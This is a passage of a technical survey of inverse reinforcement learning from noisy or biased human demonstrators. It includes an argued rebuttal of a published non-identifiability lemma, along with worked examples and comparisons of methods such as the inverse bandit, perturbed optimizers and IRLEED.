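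The street-and-depot robot shows how transfer fails. Its behaviour fits the true reward no better than the shaped reward, which gives 4.5 for trying to enter the depot and −4 for leaving. Suppose the depot door jams, so that only one attempt to enter in ten succeeds. Under the shaped reward, each failed attempt still earns 4.5, so the best policy is to leave the depot after every successful entry and start trying again. Starting from the street, this policy earns a true reward of 0.83, compared with 4.74 for entering and staying. Watching an expert with the jammed door would distinguish the two rewards, because the expert stays inside.

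*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives conditions under which a reward recovered from two experts transfers to any other transition probabilities, provided the experts share the same reward and their own transition probabilities differ enough. With a single expert, it guarantees transfer only to environments that differ slightly from the original. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) describes two grids with the same features but different layouts. A reward learned in the first grid works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first, because the second grid's routes differ from one another in fewer directions of feature space.

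Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose where to watch the expert. They assume a linear reward and an expert who randomises in a known way. An environment's information about a direction in weight space is the curvature of the expert's optimal value in that direction, which measures how much the expert's behaviour changes with the weights. At the true weights of the three-option example, and at a temperature of 1, this curvature is about 0.0074 along (1, 1) and 1.54 along (1, −1), so estimating the sum of the weights as accurately as their difference would take about 200 times as many demonstrations. Adding the do-nothing option raises the curvature along (1, 1) twelvefold, to 0.089.

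Villin and colleagues' method tries every available environment in turn until its estimate is reliable, then repeatedly picks the one that would add the most information where it is scarce. The loss in the worst environment shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n after n rounds, and they report needing up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. If the expert doesn't fit the assumed model, the guarantee includes an extra error term proportional to the expert's suboptimality. More demonstrations would not remove that term, so the method isn't guaranteed to correct the bias from a noisy crowd.

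To infer agents' rewards, a learner can watch them with different companions instead of in different environments. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model agents who each have their own reward plus their companions' average reward multiplied by an individual altruism level. A negative level means the agent wants the others to do badly. A learner that sees only one group may be unable to tell an agent's own reward from its attitude to others. The paper proves that the learner can separate the two by watching every agent in two groups, provided the agents behave differently enough in each. A total of one more agent than the group size is enough to form these groups.

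The researchers tested this in a simulated kitchen with three mildly antisocial cooks, two per shift. The learner inferred what each cook wanted, and the researchers then replaced one cook with an AI partner set to a chosen level of altruism. When the learner had data from all three pairings, the AI partner's effect on its colleague was close to that of a partner that knew the true rewards. With data from only one pairing, the error was about 13 times larger. Under a competing method that also used one pairing, raising the partner's altruism setting did not help the colleague and sometimes left them worse off. As with the reversed weights, the learner had fitted a reward to the behaviour without separating what the demonstrators valued from what made them depart from it. The learner with data from all three pairings could separate the two because it repeatedly observed the same cooks with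 different partners, but a crowd of teachers who each perform one task once provides no such comparison.

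## Whether unlimited data reveal the best policy

Maximum-entropy IRL reversed the weights because it assumed the wrong kind of noise. A learner who knew the right noise distribution might avoid that mistake, at least with enough teachers. Noothigattu and colleagues claim that in some tasks even infinitely many teachers would not reveal which policy is best, so no algorithm can be sure of beating the uniform mixture. Their proof contains an error, and the claim is false for Gaussian noise and most other common noise distributions. This objection comes from an independent calculation rather than a published reply, but a reader can check each step by hand.

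### The published claim

With unlimited data, a learner would know the choice shares exactly, but that may not be enough to identify the best policy. Lemma 4.2 applies when every error in every weight is drawn independently from the same continuous noise law. According to the lemma, for any such law there is a task in which two possible true weight vectors have different best policies but produce identical choice shares. Even a learner that knew the noise law could not tell from the data which vector was true.

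Theorem 4.3 shows that for every continuous noise law there is a task in which any algorithm that turns choice shares into a policy fails for some true weights, even if it was designed for that task and noise law. Under those weights, the algorithm earns no more than the uniform mixture, which earns less than the best policy. Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that feature matching is a sensible approach, since nothing else does better in the worst case. The lemma surprised them, and they say in a footnote that "we spent significant effort trying to prove the opposite result".

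### From two features to six

The proof starts from the options A = (1, 1), B = (2, −δ) and C = (−δ, 2), with δ unspecified. (The paper halves these numbers, which doesn't affect any choices.) Both true weights equal a number v₀, chosen so that a teacher's two noisy weights are both positive half the time. Each weight must then be positive with probability 1/√2, or about 70.7%. For Gaussian errors with σ = 1, this gives v₀ ≈ 0.545.

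B and C have equal shares at any δ, because swapping the two features swaps these options and leaves the noise distribution unchanged. As δ approaches 0, A's cone closes and its share falls to 0. As δ grows, the cone widens towards the whole region where both weights are positive, and A's share approaches one half. The share changes continuously, so it equals one third at some value δ₀, which is about 2.27 for Gaussian errors with σ = 1. All three options then have equal shares, although A is better than the others by δ₀v₀, or about 1.24.

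This part of the proof is correct, but it involves only one vector of true weights. To obtain others, Noothigattu and colleagues add further pairs of features in which the options exchange roles:

| Option | Features 1 and 2 | Features 3 and 4 | Features 5 and 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | (−δ₀, 2) | (2, −δ₀) |
| B | (2, −δ₀) | (1, 1) | (−δ₀, 2) |
| C | (−δ₀, 2) | (2, −δ₀) | (1, 1) |

The lemma uses the first four features. A is best if the true weights are (v₀, v₀, 0, 0), and B is best if they are (0, 0, v₀, v₀). In each case, the proof treats the features with zero weight as absent. This leaves the two-feature example with the options relabelled, so the shares would be one third each in both cases.

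The theorem uses all six features so that C can also be the best option. An algorithm given equal thirds must assign a probability of at most one third to at least one of A, B and C. If that option is the best, the algorithm picks a worse one at least two thirds of the time, which is no better than the uniform mixture's rate of exactly two thirds. Noothigattu and colleagues add that a suitable v₀ makes δ₀ arbitrarily large, which would widen the gap between the best option and the others.

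### The noise on worthless features

According to the proof, true weights such as (v₀, v₀, 0, 0) "completely" discard the remaining features. That is correct for the true reward but not for the teachers' choices. A teacher acts on w* + η, and in the lemma every weight has an independent error, including those whose true value is zero. Each teacher therefore gives the remaining features some random weight, which affects the teacher's choices.

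The effect is easy to calculate for Gaussian noise with σ = 1. With six features and true weights of v₀ on the first two, the difference between A and B is

A − B = (−1, 3.27, −3.27, 1, 4.27, −4.27)

The true weights make A better than B by 1.24. The noise adds a random amount to this advantage, whose standard deviation is the length of A − B, 7.74. A therefore beats B with probability Φ(1.24/7.74) = Φ(0.16), or about 56%. The same figures apply to A against C.

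The three options are also equally far apart, so the random parts of A's leads over B and C have a correlation of exactly one half. If A had no true advantage, each option would have a share of one third. The advantage raises A's share to 39.9% and leaves B and C with 30.0% each. The same method gives the shares for the other cases:

| Features | True weights of v₀ on | Best option | Share of A | Share of B | Share of C |
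|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 1 and 2 | A | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Four | 1 and 2 | A | 39.7% | 25.4% | 34.8% |
| Four | 3 and 4 | B | 25.4% | 39.7% | 34.8% |
| Six | 1 and 2 | A | 39.9% | 30.0% | 30.0% |
| Six | 3 and 4 | B | 30.0% | 39.9% | 30.0% |
| Six | 5 and 6 | C | 30.0% | 30.0% | 39.9% |

With four or six features, the shares depend on which option is best, and the best option is always the most popular. A learner could therefore solve these tasks by choosing the option teachers chose most often.

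The six-feature construction has a similar problem under other noise laws. Rearranging the features can turn any of the three options into any other without changing the distribution of the errors, so noise alone would give each option a one-third share. A true advantage raises the best option's share above one third if the noise sometimes brings that option close enough to its strongest rival for the advantage to change which one is chosen. Otherwise the share stays at one third.

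Elsewhere, the paper itself relies on adding noise to feature weights whose true value is zero. In its example of one safe action and many tempting ones, hardly any teacher would choose badly if those weights stayed at zero.

### Why no other construction would work

The lemma's proof is faulty, and for most noise laws the lemma is also false. A short argument shows that under those laws no task has the required property.

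Suppose that two true weight vectors, w and w′, lead teachers to the same average feature expectations. Consider one error vector η, and let x be the feature expectations of the best policy for w + η and y those of the best policy for w′ + η. Since each policy is optimal for its own weights,

(w + η)·(x − y) ≥ 0

(w′ + η)·(y − x) ≥ 0

Adding the two inequalities cancels the error:

(w − w′)·(x − y) ≥ 0

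In the three-option example at δ = 0.25, take w = (1, 1), w′ = (2, 1) and η = (0.1, 0). Adding η to w gives (1.1, 1), which leads to A, and adding η to w′ gives (2.1, 1), which leads to B. The two inequalities have the values 0.15 and 0.85, and their sum, 1, equals (−1, 0)·(−1, 1.25).

The average of (w − w′)·(x − y) over all the errors is the dot product of w − w′ and the difference between the two average feature vectors. That difference is zero by assumption, so the average is zero. Since (w − w′)·(x − y) is never negative, it must then be zero with probability one. Both inequalities are therefore almost always equalities, so x and y tie under the noised weights.

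But ties between different feature vectors almost never happen when the errors are independent and continuous. If two vectors differ in some feature, then for any fixed values of the other errors, only one value of the error in that feature's weight produces a tie. So x and y are the same for almost every η.

Finally, consider only errors shorter than the margins of both w and w′. For these errors, x is the best choice under w itself, and y is the best choice under w′. If such small errors have any probability at all, the two weight vectors must share their best feature expectations. (If the true weights already make several policies tie, the argument still gives one policy that is best under both vectors.)

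Identical choice shares imply identical average features. Apart from ties in the true weights, Lemma 4.2 is therefore false for every continuous noise law that allows arbitrarily small errors. This includes Gaussian noise and noise spread uniformly between −1 and 1. It also includes Gaussian noise with a mean of 5, because a learner who knows about the bias can correct for it. Theorem 4.3 is also false for all these laws. A learner with unlimited data could search for weights that reproduce the teachers' average features and then follow a policy that is best under those weights.

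The argument applies to tasks with many steps as well as to single decisions. The learner doesn't need to identify any teacher's policy, since the average over many sufficiently long trajectories is enough. Noothigattu and colleagues describe the learner as limited to what it can learn from the "average data". Feature matching uses the same data, but it reproduces the average instead of inferring which true weights would have led to it.

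The paper's recovery method assumes Gaussian noise and tests whether another weight vector fits the shares equally well but makes a different option best. Noothigattu and colleagues consider their experimental tasks solvable because they use only the two original features, without the added copies. By the argument above, the versions with copies are solvable too, and with exact shares the test would find a different best option only in a tie.

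The proceedings version by Noothigattu and colleagues contains only a sketch of the lemma's proof, with the same assumption about zero weights. Its page on the proceedings' website gives a publication date of 18 May 2021 and lists no correction. ML Anthology's list of the first author's publications, *Noothigattu, Ritesh*, has no entries after 2021. *Ph.D. Dissertations, Carnegie Mellon University* (2026) lists doctoral theses on related subjects by two of the three authors, Noothigattu's *Machine Learning and Multiagent Preferences* (2020) and Yan's *Machine Learning for Our Multi-agentic World* (2025).

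### The same argument in economics and machine learning

Economists have long used the same pair of inequalities. Allen (2019), in *Injectivity and the Law of Demand*, studies when the quantities that people buy determine the values behind their purchases. If Q(u) is the demand that results from values u, the law of demand states that

(Q(u) − Q(u′))·(u − u′) ≥ 0

for any two sets of values. Allen derives it by adding two optimality conditions, as above, and observes that averaging over people preserves it. One person's choice among a few options cannot determine that person's values, but the average demand of many varied people can.

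Allen also shows that if demand is continuous, the values that produce any given demand form a convex set, so if two sets of values explain the data equally well, everything between them does too. We therefore only need to check whether demand stays constant along some line, without comparing every pair of distant values.

Economists usually place the noise on the options instead of on the feature weights. In an additive random-utility model, each option's value to a person is a common part plus a random error, and the person chooses the option with the highest total. Noise in the weights fits this form, since option j is worth w·x_j + η·x_j to a teacher, where x_j is the option's feature vector and η·x_j is its error. Options with similar features have similar errors, so the errors are usually correlated.

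*Yogurts Choose Consumers?* (2021) proves that the choice shares determine the differences between the options' common values if the probability density of the differences between the errors is nowhere zero. Gaussian noise on the six-feature task meets this condition, so the shares reveal how much the options differ in common value. The paper notes that another of its models fails the condition because its consumers vary only within fixed limits. Allen likewise cites Norets and Takahashi (2013) to show that the noise distribution determines whether the shares are enough.

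*Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) extends this kind of result to people who must make an effort to learn about their options. It proves that different utilities lead to different choice probabilities wherever every option has a positive probability of being chosen.

The theorem in *Yogurts Choose Consumers?* does not cover tasks with many more policies than features. With two features, for example, the errors in a hundred policies' values all depend on two random numbers, so most combinations of differences between the errors are impossible. A machine learning result in *Learning with Differentiable Perturbed Optimizers* (Berthet, Blondel and colleagues, 2020) covers these tasks. The paper is about training systems that contain a discrete step, such as finding a shortest path. Small changes in such a step's inputs usually leave its output unchanged,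 so the gradient is usually zero and cannot guide training. Berthet and colleagues therefore add random noise to the inputs and use the average solution, which changes smoothly.

This is the same mathematical model as a crowd of teachers with noisy weights. Berthet and colleagues show that if the noise density is positive everywhere and the polytope is not flat, weight vectors and points inside the polytope correspond one to one. The textbook *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) repeats the result.

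In the three-option example at δ = 0.25 and σ = 1, the teachers' average was (0.891, 0.891). If the noise is Gaussian with σ = 1, only the true weights (1, 1) produce that average. Maximum-entropy IRL inferred about (−4.9, −4.9) from the same average.

The triangle in the six-feature task spans only two dimensions. Berthet and colleagues explain that in such cases the average determines the weights only up to directions perpendicular to the polytope. Changing the weights in those directions, like adding the same number to all 64 weights in Abbeel and Ng's grid, doesn't affect which policy is best.

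The noise affects the teachers' choices only through its size relative to the true weights. A learner that knows the noise is Gaussian, with mean zero and equal variance in every weight, therefore does not need to know σ. It can assume any positive value for σ and still find the best policy, although it will not learn the true size of the weights.

The data can reveal the best policy without determining the weights. Suppose the true weights are (1, 1) and each error is uniformly distributed between −0.1 and 0.1. No error vector is then longer than 0.141, which is less than the margin of 0.156, so every teacher chooses A. Many other weight vectors would produce the same unanimous choice, but the argument still guarantees that A is best under all of them because small errors are possible.

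### Noise that does hide the best policy

The lemma is true for noise distributions that leave a gap around zero. Suppose that every error in the three-option example is within 0.1 of either 2 or −2, with each sign equally likely and the errors spread evenly within those ranges. If the true weights are (1, 1), a quarter of the teachers have weights near (3, 3) and choose A, a quarter have weights near (3, −1) and choose B, and a quarter have weights near (−1, 3) and choose C. The remaining quarter have weights near (−1, −1), under which A is the worst option on average, and they divide equally between B and C. In total, 25% of teachers choose A, 37.5% choose B and 37.5% choose C.

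If the true weights are (−1, −1), the four groups have weights near (1, 1), (1, −3), (−3, 1) and (−3, −3). They make the same choices in the same proportions, but A is now the worst option instead of the best. As Allen's result implies, every pair of weights on the line between these two vectors also produces the same shares.

No algorithm can beat the uniform mixture in both situations. The mixture chooses A a quarter of the time. An algorithm that chooses A more often gets less reward than the mixture when the true weights are (−1, −1), and one that chooses A less often gets less when they are (1, 1). So Theorem 4.3's conclusion is correct for this noise law.

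A simpler task shows that the lemma holds for every noise law with such a gap. Suppose the task has one feature and two options, with feature values 1 and −1. A small positive true weight makes the first option best, and a small negative one makes the second best. If both weights are closer to zero than any possible error, the sign of each teacher's error alone determines the choice, so the share of teachers choosing each option is the same for both weights. Apart from ties, the lemma therefore holds only for noise laws with a gap around zero.

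Such a gap is an odd assumption about people, since it means that nobody is ever nearly right about any weight. A more realistic difficulty is that the noise distribution is unknown. In the three-option example, suppose the true weights are (−1, −1) and teachers overvalue both features by 2 on average, with Gaussian variation of σ = 1 around that bias. Their noisy weights have the same distribution as those of unbiased teachers with the same σ whose true weights are (1, 1). Both cases therefore produce the same data, although A is the best option in one and the worst in the other.

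Knowing that the noise is unbiased is not enough to identify the best policy, even with unlimited data. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.49 around (1, 1) gives A a share of 25%, and so does the noise with a gap around (−1, −1). Both noise distributions are symmetric around zero, so neither is biased.

Maximum-entropy IRL can go wrong for the same reason. Berthet and colleagues note that when independent Gumbel errors are added directly to the options' values, the probability of choosing an option grows exponentially with its value. For a single decision, this is the maximum-entropy model. The model's weights of −4.9 are therefore the correct explanation of the shares if each option has its own Gumbel error, while (1, 1) is correct if the errors are Gaussian and in the weights. We cannot tell from the shares alone which kind of error the teachers made.

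Equal thirds in the six-feature task are ambiguous in the same way. They arise if only the first two weights vary between teachers and the true weights are v₀ on features 1 and 2, in which case A is best. They also arise if only the third and fourth weights vary and the true weights are v₀ on features 3 and 4, in which case B is best. The published proof in effect compares these two cases, but they have different noise laws, and the lemma requires the same law throughout.

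The original construction does work if the noise is multiplicative, so that weights of zero stay at zero. Suppose that each teacher multiplies every true weight by e^ε, where ε is a standard normal error. With equal true weights on two features, a teacher chooses A when neither noised weight exceeds the other by a factor of more than 1 + δ. The logarithm of the ratio of the two weights has a standard deviation of √2, so A's share is one third when

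ln(1 + δ) = 0.43 × √2 = 0.61

which gives δ ≈ 0.84. In the six-feature task with this δ, the shares are equal thirds whichever pair of features matters. Even a learner who knows everything about how the noise works cannot tell whether A, B or C is best, and no algorithm does better than the uniform mixture in the worst case.

Under additive noise, teachers give some weight to things that should not matter, whereas under multiplicative noise they exaggerate or neglect what matters but never care about anything irrelevant. Rawls's analogy, which the paper uses to justify its model, does not show which account of teachers is right, because a person who departs from a common moral rule may misjudge the importance of a relevant consideration or be swayed by an irrelevant one.

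### How many teachers it takes

Even when unlimited data would reveal the best policy, identifying it can require many teachers. In the six-feature task with Gaussian noise and σ = 1, A's share is about 10 percentage points higher than B's or C's. Among 500 teachers, A would be the most common choice about 99% of the time. If σ rises to 10 with the same options and true weights, the shares become 34.0%, 33.0% and 33.0%. Reaching the same reliability then requires roughly 50,000 teachers.

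Counting choices works here because the noise affects all three options in the same way. In the two-feature example at δ = 0.25 and σ = 1, however, the best option, A, is the least popular, and data from more teachers would only make that more certain. To identify A as best, a learner has to model how the noise turns true weights into choices.

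## Recovering the true weights by modelling the noise

If a learner knows the noise law, it can predict how often teachers would choose each policy under any candidate for the true weights. It can then search for the weights under which its predictions match the teachers' choices. Noothigattu and colleagues worked out this method for single decisions, and it extends to tasks with many steps but requires more computation. Other methods don't need a noise law, but they need different information about the teachers.

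### The inverse bandit

A multi-armed bandit is a task with one state and m options. In the inverse multi-armed bandit problem, as Noothigattu and colleagues define it, the learner sees only which option each teacher chooses. Option j has features x_j, and the errors in the weights are independent and Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The goal is to find the option that is best under the true weights.

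A teacher with weights w + η chooses option k if it beats every rival. Let X_k be a matrix with one row, x_k − x_j, for each rival j. The teacher chooses k when every entry of X_k(w + η) is positive, so the predicted share of option k is

Q(w)_k = Pr(−X_kη ≤ X_kw) = F_k(X_kw)

where F_k is the cumulative distribution function of a Gaussian vector with mean zero and covariance σ²X_kX_kᵀ. For option A at δ = 0.25, the two entries of X_Aw are A's leads over B and C, −w₁ + 1.25w₂ and 1.25w₁ − w₂. At the true weights (1, 1), both leads are 0.25. With σ = 1, the noise in each lead has a standard deviation of 1.60. The correlation between the two is −0.98, because an error that helps A against B usually hurts it against C. Both leads stay positive for only 12.7% of teachers.

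The learner compares these predictions with the observed shares, Q̃, by minimising the cross-entropy

−Σ_k Q̃_k log Q(w)_k

Minimising the cross-entropy yields the weights that make the teachers' choices most probable. It is lowest when the predicted shares equal the observed ones. If the observed shares are exactly 12.7%, 43.6% and 43.6%, the cross-entropy falls from 1.061 at zero weights to 0.986 at the true weights.

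This function is convex, so a learner can minimise it by gradient descent without getting stuck at a local minimum that is not global. A Gaussian density is log-concave, meaning that its logarithm is concave, and so is its cumulative distribution function. Each log F_k(X_kw) is therefore concave in w, and the negative weighted sum is convex. Theorem 5.1 in the paper states this result on the condition that every X_kX_kᵀ is invertible, which means that the m − 1 rows of X_k must be linearly independent. This requires at least m − 1 features. Two features are just enough for three options, but adding the option of doing nothing would require a third.

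A separate argument shows that convexity does not depend on the rank condition. The share of option k is the probability that w + η falls in k's cone, which is a convex set. Prékopa's theorem implies that this probability is a log-concave function of w whenever the noise density is log-concave. Convexity therefore holds for any number of options, and for other log-concave noise such as uniform or Laplace errors. The rank condition matters only for the paper's gradient formula, which assumes that each F_k has a density.

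That formula describes how a change in the weights moves teachers from one option to another. The gradient of option k's share is

∇Q(w)_k = Σ_j p_kj r_kj (x_k − x_j)

Here p_kj is the probability density of a tie between k and j, and r_kj is the probability that k beats all the other options given that tie. Only teachers close to a wall between two cones change their choice when the weights move slightly. The learner computes the gradient of the cross-entropy by multiplying each ∇Q(w)_k by −Q̃_k/Q(w)_k and adding the results.

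Noothigattu and colleagues also propose a test of whether the data determine which option is best. After finding weights that reproduce the observed shares, the learner solves the problem again for each rival, requiring the rival to beat the best option found so far. If one of these constrained problems also reproduces the shares, the data are consistent with two different answers. With Gaussian noise this can happen only when options tie, but the constrained fits are still useful with limited data because they measure how much better one option fits the data than another. Suppose 500 teachers' choices match the expected shares at δ = 0.25 and σ = 1. The best-fitting weights that rank B at least as high as A make those choices about 40 times less probable than the true weights do.

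### Experiments with 500 teachers

In randomly generated tasks, the best option is usually the most popular, so a learner can find it by counting choices. Noothigattu and colleagues therefore tested their algorithm on the three-option example, where counting can fail. They used 500 simulated teachers in each run and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

They first fixed σ at 1 and varied δ from 0.01 to 3. The most popular option went from almost never being the best one to almost always being the best one as δ rose past about 1. (By direct calculation, A's share reaches one third, the crossover point, at a δ of about 0.9.) The algorithm already recovered A in every run when δ was well below the crossover, and did badly only when δ was very close to zero. They then fixed δ at 1 and varied σ from 0.01 to 5. Counting choices failed once σ rose much above 1, while the algorithm's success rate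 stayed close to 100% well beyond that and fell only at very high noise.

The algorithm often fails to find A when A's cone is narrow. At δ = 0.01, the learner chooses A only if its estimate of the second weight is between 0.99 and 1.01 times the first. An approximate calculation for 500 teachers at σ = 1 suggests that the algorithm finds A in under 10% of runs at δ = 0.01, about 75% at δ = 0.1, and about 99% at δ = 0.25. At δ = 1 and σ = 5, it finds A in roughly 85% of runs.

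More teachers help with this kind of failure. In further runs with 250 and 1,000 teachers, counting started to work at the same point, but the algorithm did much better at high noise with 1,000 teachers than with 250.

These experiments favour the method because the simulated noise follows exactly the law that the algorithm assumes. They do not show how well the method would work with real people.

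### Tasks with many steps

Noothigattu and colleagues say that going beyond single decisions is very difficult and that they know of no existing work that applies directly. The closest work they found, by Syed and Schapire (2008), requires the learner to know whether each feature is good or bad, but noisy teachers may disagree about that. There are also too many policies, 4^400, for a learner to estimate a separate share for each.

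A learner can avoid the shares by using average feature expectations instead. Let G(w) be the value that a teacher with noised weights w + η expects from the policy it considers best, averaged over the noise:

G(w) = E[max_π (w + η)·μ(π)]

For each η, the maximum of these linear functions of w is convex, so their average G is convex too. The gradient of the maximum is the vector μ of the policy that achieves it. The gradient of G is therefore the average feature expectations of teachers whose true weights are w. If μ̂ is the observed average, the learner minimises

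G(w) − w·μ̂

The gradient of this function is the predicted average minus the observed average, so the two are equal at the minimum. When the noise makes G strictly convex, as Gaussian noise does for a polytope that is not flat, only one weight vector makes them equal.

Berthet and colleagues study this function for optimisation problems in general, as one of a family of convex losses known as Fenchel–Young losses. They do not discuss teachers or reward learning, but their method carries over directly:

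1. Draw one or more error vectors η from the noise law.
2. For each, compute the best policy for the weights w + η.
3. Average the feature expectations of these policies.
4. Move w a small step in the direction of the observed average minus this predicted average.

The learner repeats these steps until the weights settle. It needs the same ordinary planner that apprenticeship learning uses and a way to draw random errors. One draw per step can be enough, because errors in the predicted average tend to cancel over many steps. Berthet and colleagues trained a neural network to infer the cost of crossing different terrain from 10,000 maps, each marked with the shortest path between two corners. With one draw per step, the network accurately predicted shortest paths on new maps after a few passes through the data.

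In the three-option example, the learner can start with both weights at zero. A's share is then 3.5%, its cone's fraction of the circle, and the predicted average is 0.035 × 1 + 0.965 × 0.875 = 0.879 for each feature. The observed average at σ = 1 is 0.891, so the learner raises both weights. Maximum-entropy IRL starts from equal shares, which give an average of 0.917, and lowers them. An independent calculation extends the comparison to other weights:

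| Value of both weights | Average predicted with Gaussian noise in the weights | Average predicted by maximum-entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| −4.9 | 0.875 | 0.891 |
| 0 | 0.879 | 0.917 |
| 0.5 | 0.884 | 0.920 |
| 1 | 0.891 | 0.924 |

If each option had its own Gumbel error instead, G(w) would become log Z(w), and minimising G(w) − w·μ̂ would be maximum-entropy IRL. The two methods take the same kind of step and differ only in the noise they assume.

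In the three-option example, the average features determine the shares, so this method and the inverse bandit give the same answer. With more options, several sets of shares can produce the same average, and the inverse bandit uses information that the average omits. In long tasks, the learner can still estimate the average features but rarely has that extra information, because one trajectory seldom reveals a teacher's whole policy.

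### What the method costs

The table also shows why the method needs many teachers. Raising both weights from 0 to 1 changes the predicted average by only 0.012, so a small sampling error in the observed average becomes a large error in the weights. Berthet and colleagues derive a large-sample formula for this error and show that the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. With 500 teachers in the three-option example at σ = 1, the formula gives a standard error of about 0.13 for the average of the two weights and about 0.08 for their difference. With 50 teachers, the number used in the gridworld experiments, the learner would choose A only about 60% of the time.

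The method also requires a lot of computation. Taking a thousand steps with one draw each means solving a thousand planning problems, while Abbeel and Ng's driving experiment used 30 rounds for each style. The draws within a step are independent, so several computers can share the work, and the solution for one set of weights is often a good starting point for the next. The convergence argument assumes that the planner finds the best policy each time, which is harder to guarantee in large tasks.

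The learner also needs the right noise distribution, although some mistakes about it are harmless. Suppose teachers agree that the second weight is 1, but their first weights have a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2. The shares of A, B and C are then 9.0%, 45.0% and 46.0%. A learner that assumes equal noise in both weights, with σ = 1, infers weights of about (0.64, 0.66) and still chooses A. Even a small shared bias can mislead the learner. If teachers overvalue the first feature by 0.3 on average, a learner that assumes unbiased noise infers weights of (1.3, 1) from unlimited data and chooses B.

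### Shoppers whose tastes vary

The learner can also estimate part of the noise law. Birge, Li and Sun (2022), in *Learning from Stochastically Revealed Preference*, consider shoppers who each buy the bundle of products they value most within a budget. The learner sees prices, budgets and purchases, but not how much each shopper values each product. The paper scales each shopper's values to a vector of length 1, which doesn't change what they buy, and assumes that these vectors follow a von Mises–Fisher distribution, which is a Gaussian restricted to the surface of a sphere. The learner estimates the distribution's mean direction, which corresponds to the true weights, and its concentration, which shows how closely individual shoppers agree with those weights.

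Each purchase reveals only a region that the shopper's values lie in, just as a teacher's choice reveals only a cone. The learner could look for a point common to all the regions if the shoppers were identical, but when they vary there may be no such point, and it has to find a distribution of values that gives each region the right probability. These probabilities have no simple formula, so Birge and colleagues estimate them by simulation. They draw samples from the posterior, the distribution that describes which parameters are plausible given the data.

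They prove that as the number of shoppers grows, the posterior concentrates on parameters that predict nearly the same purchases as the true ones. If no other parameters predict exactly the same purchases, the posterior converges to the true parameters. Whether that condition holds depends on the prices and budgets. If every shopper's purchase narrows the values down to the same region, the data give little information about the distribution, so varied prices and budgets help in the same way as observing an expert in several environments.

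The paper also bounds how far the purchases predicted from a posterior sample can be from those that are best under the true mean direction, even if the data do not determine the parameters. This bound cannot always hold. Suppose shoppers can afford one of two equally priced products, and the mean direction very slightly favours one. For any number of shoppers, the difference can be small enough that about half the posterior samples favour the wrong product. Yet the bound falls towards zero as the number of shoppers grows, whatever the size of the difference.

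In simulations with up to ten products, predictive accuracy was between 92.6% and 99.9%. With 25 products, it fell to between 57% and 69%. Birge and colleagues attribute the drop to running their sampler for only 1,000 iterations, but suspect the problem also becomes inherently harder as products are added. They suggest that a learner able to set prices and budgets should study a few products at a time.

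They also consider shoppers who all share exactly the same values, except for a small fraction who may behave in any way. They look for the values consistent with the most purchases. This method suits a population with a few outliers, but not teachers whose weights are all noisy. In the three-option example at σ = 1, it would favour weights in the cone of B or C, because those are the most common choices.

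### Fitting each demonstrator separately

When each demonstration is labelled with its demonstrator, a learner can estimate each demonstrator's errors instead of assuming a distribution for them. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025) do this with a method called IRLEED. It gives demonstrator i the weights w + ε_i, where w is shared and ε_i is a personal bias. It also gives each demonstrator a precision β_i, and those with higher precision more consistently choose actions that are good under their personal weights. The model therefore covers noise in both the weights and single actions.

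IRLEED extends maximum-entropy IRL. Let g_i be the average features in demonstrator i's data minus the features that the model predicts for that demonstrator. The gradients of the log-likelihood are

- for the shared weights w: Σ β_i g_i
- for the bias ε_i: β_i g_i
- for the precision β_i: (w + ε_i)·g_i

Each demonstrator's bias adjusts until the model matches that demonstrator. The shared weights depend on all demonstrators, with precise ones having more influence. A demonstrator's precision falls if they earn less than the model predicts under their own estimated reward. Setting every bias to zero and every precision to one gives ordinary maximum-entropy IRL.

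The likelihood does not determine the shared weights and the biases separately, because adding any vector to w and subtracting it from every ε_i leaves all predictions unchanged. Beliaev and Pedarsani therefore prove only that the true weights are one of many solutions, and they warn that the method could set the shared reward to zero and explain each demonstrator's behaviour by bias alone. In their more general version, where neural networks represent the rewards, they penalise large biases to discourage this.

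The strength of the penalty can change the signs of the recovered weights. In an independent calculation, the method was applied to the three-option example with δ = 0.25, σ = 1 and every precision fixed at one. A very strong penalty removes the biases, which leaves maximum-entropy IRL and its reversed weights of about (−4.9, −4.9). A very weak penalty allows the model to fit each teacher's choice almost perfectly, and the smallest biases that do so are deviations from equal, positive shared weights, under which A is best. The teachers' choices are the same in both cases, so the learner cannot use them to set the penalty.

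IRLEED did well in experiments despite the lack of a guarantee. In a gridworld, Beliaev and Pedarsani simulated five demonstrators at each of 121 combinations of bias and precision. IRLEED's policies earned on average 30.3% more than those from maximum-entropy IRL, and the advantage was greatest when demonstrators were precise but strongly biased. The simulated demonstrators followed the model that IRLEED assumes, so the comparison favoured IRLEED.

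Later tests compared IRLEED with inverse soft-Q learning (IQ), a standard method that treats all demonstrators as one. In the game Lunar Lander, with imprecise and biased simulated demonstrators, IRLEED scored 1.28 times as much as the best demonstrator, while IQ scored 0.68 times as much. Both methods could practise in the game. On two Atari games with a mixture of simulated and human data, IRLEED scored on average 17% higher than IQ and 41% higher than ILEED, an earlier method that models precision but not bias. In a simulated hopping task, IRLEED made better use of mixed demonstrations than IQ did, but neither did as well as when it learned from the expert's demonstration alone. Apart from the gridworld test, the experiments measured only performance, not whether the learned reward was correct.

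### Limits on how badly teachers perform

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) uses limits on regret instead of a noise distribution. It assumes one optimal expert and several weaker ones, such as a professional racing driver and some amateurs. A weaker expert's regret is how far their expected return falls below the optimal expert's, and the learner knows an upper limit on it that holds from any state. The learner keeps every reward under which the best expert is optimal and the others are within their limits.

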